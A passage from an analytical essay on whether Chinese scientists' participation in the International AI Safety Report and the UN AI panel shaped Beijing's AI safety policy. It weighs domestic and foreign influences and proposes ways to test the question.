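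Seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024, a month before the first full Safety Report appeared. The drafters could have read the interim edition, but they also had Chinese law and the published frameworks of American developers to work from. Zeng and his co-authors cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside the Chinese commitments when they describe good practice in the industry.

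### Whether the Chinese scientists made the difference

The evidence above shows some Chinese interest in both assessments. It is much harder to show that Chinese participation caused that interest, because other good explanations do not depend on Zeng, Song or the other Chinese participants.

Beijing wanted the UN to lead on AI before the panel had any members, and Ma praised the panel five months before the Assembly appointed Song and Wang. Zeng and his co-authors seem to have drafted their plans for the panel in late 2025, also before anyone knew who would sit on it. China would probably have welcomed the panel with two different Chinese members, or perhaps with only one.

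Chinese concern about AI risk also has domestic origins. Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, traces it to a 2017 State Council plan that called for safe and controllable AI. She distinguishes worries about how people use AI now, such as in finance or healthcare, from worries about what future systems might do. She adds that China's experience of regulating the internet shaped its AI rules.

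Even Xi's call in July 2026 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response has a domestic precedent. Chen and Gu note that the State Council asked for the same three things in its August 2025 "AI Plus" guidelines, when the General Assembly had only just created the UN panel. Officials drafting Xi's speech could therefore have taken the list from those guidelines.

Chinese researchers also produce their own evidence. Chen and Gu describe a study by the company Dongbi Tech Data and the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics that tested 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 high-risk science questions. An official worried about models giving dangerous answers could start with that study instead of a foreign report.

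If Bengio's ideas did reach Beijing, they may have done so through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yao and Zhang helped him found. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published an account of the April 2026 meeting in London that named him and Yao alongside Bengio. It gave the two men more prominence than Xinhua or China Daily gave any Chinese contributor to the two assessments. If the authorities in Beijing did pick up a warning about AI-driven cyberattacks from Yao, outsiders could not tell whether it came from the dialogue or from a draft of the Safety Report.

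Chinese scholars also seem willing to cite foreign work. Yao Xu and his colleagues at Fudan cite Stanford University's AI Index at least eight times, far more often than they cite the Safety Report. Zeng and his co-authors cite Stanford, RAND and the Brookings Institution. These publications found readers in China without a nominee from Beijing. The scholars used them because they had good data or, in the case of a Brookings article, because its argument that export controls could harm the United States was convenient.

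A better argument for participation is that Chinese writers have not criticized the Safety Report as they have other international work on AI. The Fudan study criticizes a few rich countries for making AI rules that everyone else has to live with, citing the European Union's AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima process and an OECD partnership. The Safety Report has a British secretariat and mostly Western writers, yet it escapes that criticism and earns praise. Including Chinese scientists may have removed an obvious objection, but the gentler treatment could also be because the report sets no rules.

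#### What would settle it

No public document currently connects the Chinese scientists to a decision in Beijing. The simplest proof of a connection would be an official citing Chinese authorship as a reason to trust a finding. Another would be a ministry inviting Zeng, Song or Wang to present a report and then using that report in a rule.

Borrowed terms might help to trace the Safety Report's findings into Chinese documents. The report uses "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The British summary translates this as 证据困境, and the UN panel has adopted the English phrase. If the Chinese term turned up in a TC260 document, the source would be fairly clear. By July 2026 the term had not caught on at Fudan, where Yao Xu and his colleagues describe much the same problem but call it the "Collingridge dilemma", after a British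 scholar who wrote about it in 1980.

Even if a Chinese standard clearly borrowed from the Safety Report, that would show only that its drafters had read the report. Showing that Chinese participation mattered would require comparing the report's influence with that of similar work that had no Chinese participants. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which China has not joined, publishes results from joint tests of advanced models. If Chinese standards repeatedly used the Safety Report but not equally relevant results from the network, that would suggest participation mattered, though the Safety Report's broader scope might explain some of the difference.

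A survey experiment would give a cleaner answer. Researchers could show Chinese AI specialists the same page of findings, with the Chinese contributors named on half of the copies, and ask how much they trusted it and whether the process seemed fair. The question about fairness would help measure legitimacy, which a list of citations cannot do. Scholars and company engineers might well take part, but officials, whose answers would matter most, almost certainly would not.
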